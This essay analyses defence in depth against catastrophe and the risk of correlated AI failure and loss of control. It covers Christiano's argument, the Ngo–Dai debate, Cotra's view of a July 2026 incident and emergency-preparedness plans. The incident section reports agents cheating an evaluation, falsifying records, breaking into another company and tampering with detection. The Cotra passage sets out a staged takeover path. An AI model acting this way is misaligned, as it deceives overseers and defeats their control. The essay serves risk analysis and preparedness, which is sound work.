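Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence against the largest disasters. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and rebuild. The probability that a particular risk causes extinction is

p = c × g × e

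where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience. Halving any of the three halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how easily each can be halved, and they expect that a large enough budget should usually cover all three. The same layers apply to a country's hospitals or payment system, if p is the chance of losing the service permanently.

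The formula is easy to misuse, because g and e are the chances of failure after the earlier layers have already failed. Suppose that each layer, taken alone, fails one time in ten. Multiplying the three gives 0.1%. But suppose also that a fifth of the events that get past prevention disable both of the other layers directly, for example by cutting off the network that emergency teams and hospitals share. The chance that all three fail is then

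0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 2.08%

which is about 21 times as high. Halving the response layer's separate failures lowers this only to 2.04%. Halving the share of events that disable both layers lowers it to 1.09%. As with a firm's backups, a shared cause of failure matters far more than the quality of each layer.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognise that interactions between layers are a problem, but leave them out of their calculation. They describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to the one where the collision happened that they could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off, which removed a safeguard. They also advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

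A failure that spreads is harder to stop if it hampers cooperation, looks harmless at first or moves very fast, and faulty AI agents could do all three.

### Christiano's argument about correlated failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that automated systems could eventually fail together in a way that people could not reverse. He reasoned that training keeps whatever performs well, and that a system that seeks influence for its own sake performs well because doing so earns it more work and trust. Training may therefore not remove such a system.

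Companies, governments and armies hand over more of their work to AI systems. Some of these systems fail badly, and people fix the failures they can see. Deeper repairs are expensive, and people who handle the small failures well may never face a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to pay for those repairs. Eventually they reach a point where "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure".

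The failure probably begins during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems malfunction, which puts others in conditions that their training did not cover, and those malfunction too. Systems that behaved well only to gain influence now have more to gain from the disorder than from continuing to behave well. Christiano distinguishes this from an ordinary accident because the systems are still there afterwards and are too capable for people to remove.

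In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the position to that of an employer who has delegated everything to 100 billion artificial workers. The employer has nobody else to do the work, and nearly everyone who could roll back the change opposes doing so. A later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, adds that AI may also take over the work of understanding the areas it operates in. People would then lose the knowledge they need to judge whether anything is wrong.

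In this account, recovery fails both because people depend on the systems and because the systems resist removal, but dependence alone could be enough. If a country's hospitals could not schedule, prescribe or order supplies without one company's models, a faulty update could do lasting harm even if the models did not resist removal.

Christiano was describing what failure would look like rather than predicting it. He wrote in the comments under the post that his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

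### The premises in 2026

The table compares each premise with the evidence available in December 2026. The adoption figures come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts that appeared in February.

| Premise | Evidence | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot do essential work without AI | Adoption ranges from over 50% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 10% in many poorer countries | Countries, but it measures use, not dependence |
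| Some systems seek influence while appearing to behave | OpenAI's agents gained access and falsified records, mainly to pass a test | One company |
| People do not repair the deeper problem | OpenAI's first repair lasted two days; it later paused some training and added monitoring | One company |
| Many systems fail together | Agents sharing a model often failed on the same tasks; CrowdStrike's update hit 8.5 million machines | Experiments, and firms in many countries |
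| People cannot recover | No known case | Extrapolation to societies |

The fourth premise has the best support, because firms share suppliers and a single fault can stop thousands of firms. The CrowdStrike outage is also the best evidence that the fifth premise doesn't follow directly from the fourth, because nearly everyone recovered within two weeks.

The first premise is the hardest to judge from existing figures. In the United States, reported use of AI ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, but these figures don't show how much each sector depends on AI. A builder who never uses AI may still depend on a bank, a fuel supplier and a telephone network that do, and a bank that uses AI every day may be able to manage without it for a month. A country would learn more from a timed test without AI, like the booking firm's.

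Evidence on the second premise has changed quickly. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that AI systems lacked the capacity for the sustained autonomous operation that a loss of control would require. By July, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages for weeks and had broken into another company. Part of the report's assessment is therefore out of date. The agents were mostly trying to cheat in an evaluation, so the events do not establish that they wanted lasting influence. An agent with that motive can still do great damage, but it has less reason to keep resisting once the evaluation is over.

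### Ngo's objection and Dai's reply

In the comments, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned Christiano's last steps. Ngo expected the most influential systems to police one another and strengthen the safeguards, because they also have the most to lose from a catastrophe. He compared them to the world's leaders. Society might not recover if they all launched coups on the same day, but that does not make simultaneous coups likely.

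Wei Dai replied that a system might gain influence faster through a catastrophe than by working within the rules, especially if it expected people to take its influence back. The systems also would not need a detailed agreement. Many military commanders in China's warlord era seized power at around the same time without one.

Ngo answered that the dispute depended on whether enough systems could coordinate while others opposed them. That seemed difficult if each system had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Ngo later found the post too vague about which shocks would be irreversible. For example, it was unclear whether AI had to control armies or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough. Ngo also lowered their probability for the scenario.

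The objection is strong when applied to a deliberate seizure of power, but much weaker when applied to an accident, because a system can have every reason to avoid a catastrophe and still cause one by mistake. The July incident also weakens the objection a little, because hundreds of agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart managed to cooperate. But they were copies of a few models working on the same evaluation, which makes cooperation easier than it would be among rival companies' systems.

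### Cotra's judgement of the July incident

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face, judged it "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer. Cotra was giving a personal view, writing that it "feels like" more than half. The figure describes how far the incident went towards a takeover, not the probability that one will happen.

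Cotra compared the incident with the known cases of cheating from six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test or read an answer file. In July, about 1,200 agents found ways to communicate and worked on projects that outlasted any one of them. Some accepted failure on their own task so that the group could learn. Cotra saw a large jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deception, and reasoned that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

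The rest of the path has several stages:

1. Agents establish the hidden operation and tamper with the systems meant to detect it.
2. They bring newer and more capable models into it.
3. The company delegates more of its work to those models, until the hidden group controls how it develops AI.
4. Governments and armies come to depend on the same models, which puts military force within the group's reach.

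Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first stage within about six months of late August 2026, or by around the end of February 2027. Agents capable of it might still not do it. Cotra also warned that the next group might hide much better, since this group made little effort to avoid people.

The incident gives some support to the first two stages, because agents did falsify some records and a different model later reused a stolen signing key. The third and fourth stages are extrapolation. They require a company, and then governments, to keep handing over work for months without an effective check. In July the agents ran on OpenAI's computers. Staff took far too long to find and stop them, but the company kept its authority, its staff and its ability to switch machines off.

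Describing the incident as a percentage of the way to takeover also suggests that the remaining steps resemble the completed ones. Going from a shared message board to control of a company may be much harder than going from one cheating agent to 1,200, or it could be easier if each step gives agents better tools for the next. We can't tell which from the incident.

### The case that recovery stays possible

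In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make perhaps the fullest case that organisations adopt AI far more slowly than developers improve it. They argue that procedures, laws and habits have to change first, and that adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, people have time to notice failures and adapt while the old ways of working still exist.

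Christiano replies to part of this in his post. He argues that competition pushes states to adopt AI before they are ready, because those that slow down may fall behind economically and militarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar pressure on companies to spend less on safeguards. Slow adoption also does not help sectors that have already adopted AI, and the earliest adopters, such as software and cloud computing, are the ones that other sectors need for their repairs.

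Using different models also gives some protection. If hospitals in one region use a different model from those in the next, a faulty update to one model leaves the hospitals using the other able to take patients. Carl Shulman, who also commented on Christiano's post, imagined AI systems taking over some countries while other countries kept control of their AI, but he thought such halfway outcomes were usually unstable. People who still had trustworthy AI would use it to reverse the damage, and people who had lost the power to reverse it would go on to lose nearly everything. Variety also protects less if different models make similar mistakes, which earlier experiments suggest they increasingly do.

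In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues for physical fallbacks because no system, however intelligent, can get around physical and mathematical limits. For example, a valve that only a person can turn stays under human control even if the AI is far better at planning. Gruetzemacher wants such limits built into power stations and autonomous machines, so that regaining control might be extremely costly but never impossible.

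Christiano might accept most of this, since he concedes in the post that people could withstand a correlated failure if they made a large and expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone will pay to keep manual backups such as valves. On present evidence, those who think societies can still recover have the better case, because every known failure has ended in recovery or left most of the economy working. But that evidence is a poor guide to a future in which the manual valves are gone and fewer people remember how to use them.

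### Preparing for a loss of control

Governments and researchers have begun to plan for a loss of control, though most of their plans are still proposals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds that the term "loss of control" appears in California's SB 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and some companies' safety policies, but that there is no shared understanding of what it means in practice. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, finds no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger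 an emergency response. It recommends agreed warning signs, regular training exercises, mandatory reporting and protection for employees who raise concerns.

Some countries could build on their existing emergency systems. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes using China's national emergency system, which dates from the early 2000s and has established plans and institutions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists incident response among its research priorities, which suggests that much about it remains unsettled.

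Gruetzemacher's plan is more specific about the order of work. It recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, for accidents such as many agents competing for the same resources faster than people can follow. If a system works against its operators, the plan recommends measures that officials approve and escalate step by step, from isolating one site to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, electric power. Responders must remove the threat before they lift these measures, or the threat will resume, as it did after OpenAI's first repair.

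Measures this large can themselves disable recovery. Switching off a national network also cuts off the engineers, hospitals and suppliers needed for the repair, much as the Rogers outage did by accident. Nobody has tested these measures against a real AI system, so judgements of how well they would work rest on reasoning alone.

RAND has rehearsed the decisions such a failure would require, but not the use of the controls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025, with 11 to 14 participants each time. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled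 AI agents were behind the attack and had spread around the world.

The players' needs closely resembled those of the booking firm:

| What the players needed | What they found |
|---|---|
| A way to stop the systems | No means of shutting down selected machines; they did not know which ones to disconnect |
| An out-of-band channel | One group realised that the agents had probably compromised ordinary communications |
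| Backups | They wanted spare systems for finance, food and health care |
| Knowledge of the cause | Their best response to China, to terrorists and to a rogue AI conflicted with one another |
| A plan | They did not think the United States had one |

The conflict over the cause is worse for a government than for a firm. The booking firm can start the same repair whatever deleted its data, but the players would have prepared for war if China had launched the attack and would have needed China's help if an AI had. But they found some measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres.

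Smith and colleagues' exercises are good evidence of what experienced people think is missing. The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread, so the exercises don't show how likely such an attack is. They also don't show how long a real recovery would take. To measure that, a government would have to switch off a working system, perhaps by having one region's hospitals work for a day without their usual network.

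The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on whether measures to make societies more resilient to AI are effective. It cites Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when New York's airports reopened fairly quickly but flights remained delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail. Spending on resilience is also small. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded up to 4 million pounds for projects that protect wider society, while private investors put 33.9 billion dollars into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged 25 billion dollars, but that covers other causes as well as resilience.

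Individual organisations can do part of this cheaply. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will order a necessary shutdown more readily if they know people can manage without the systems for a while. Each evening, the booking firm could help by sending every dentist a one-page printable list of the next two weeks' appointments.
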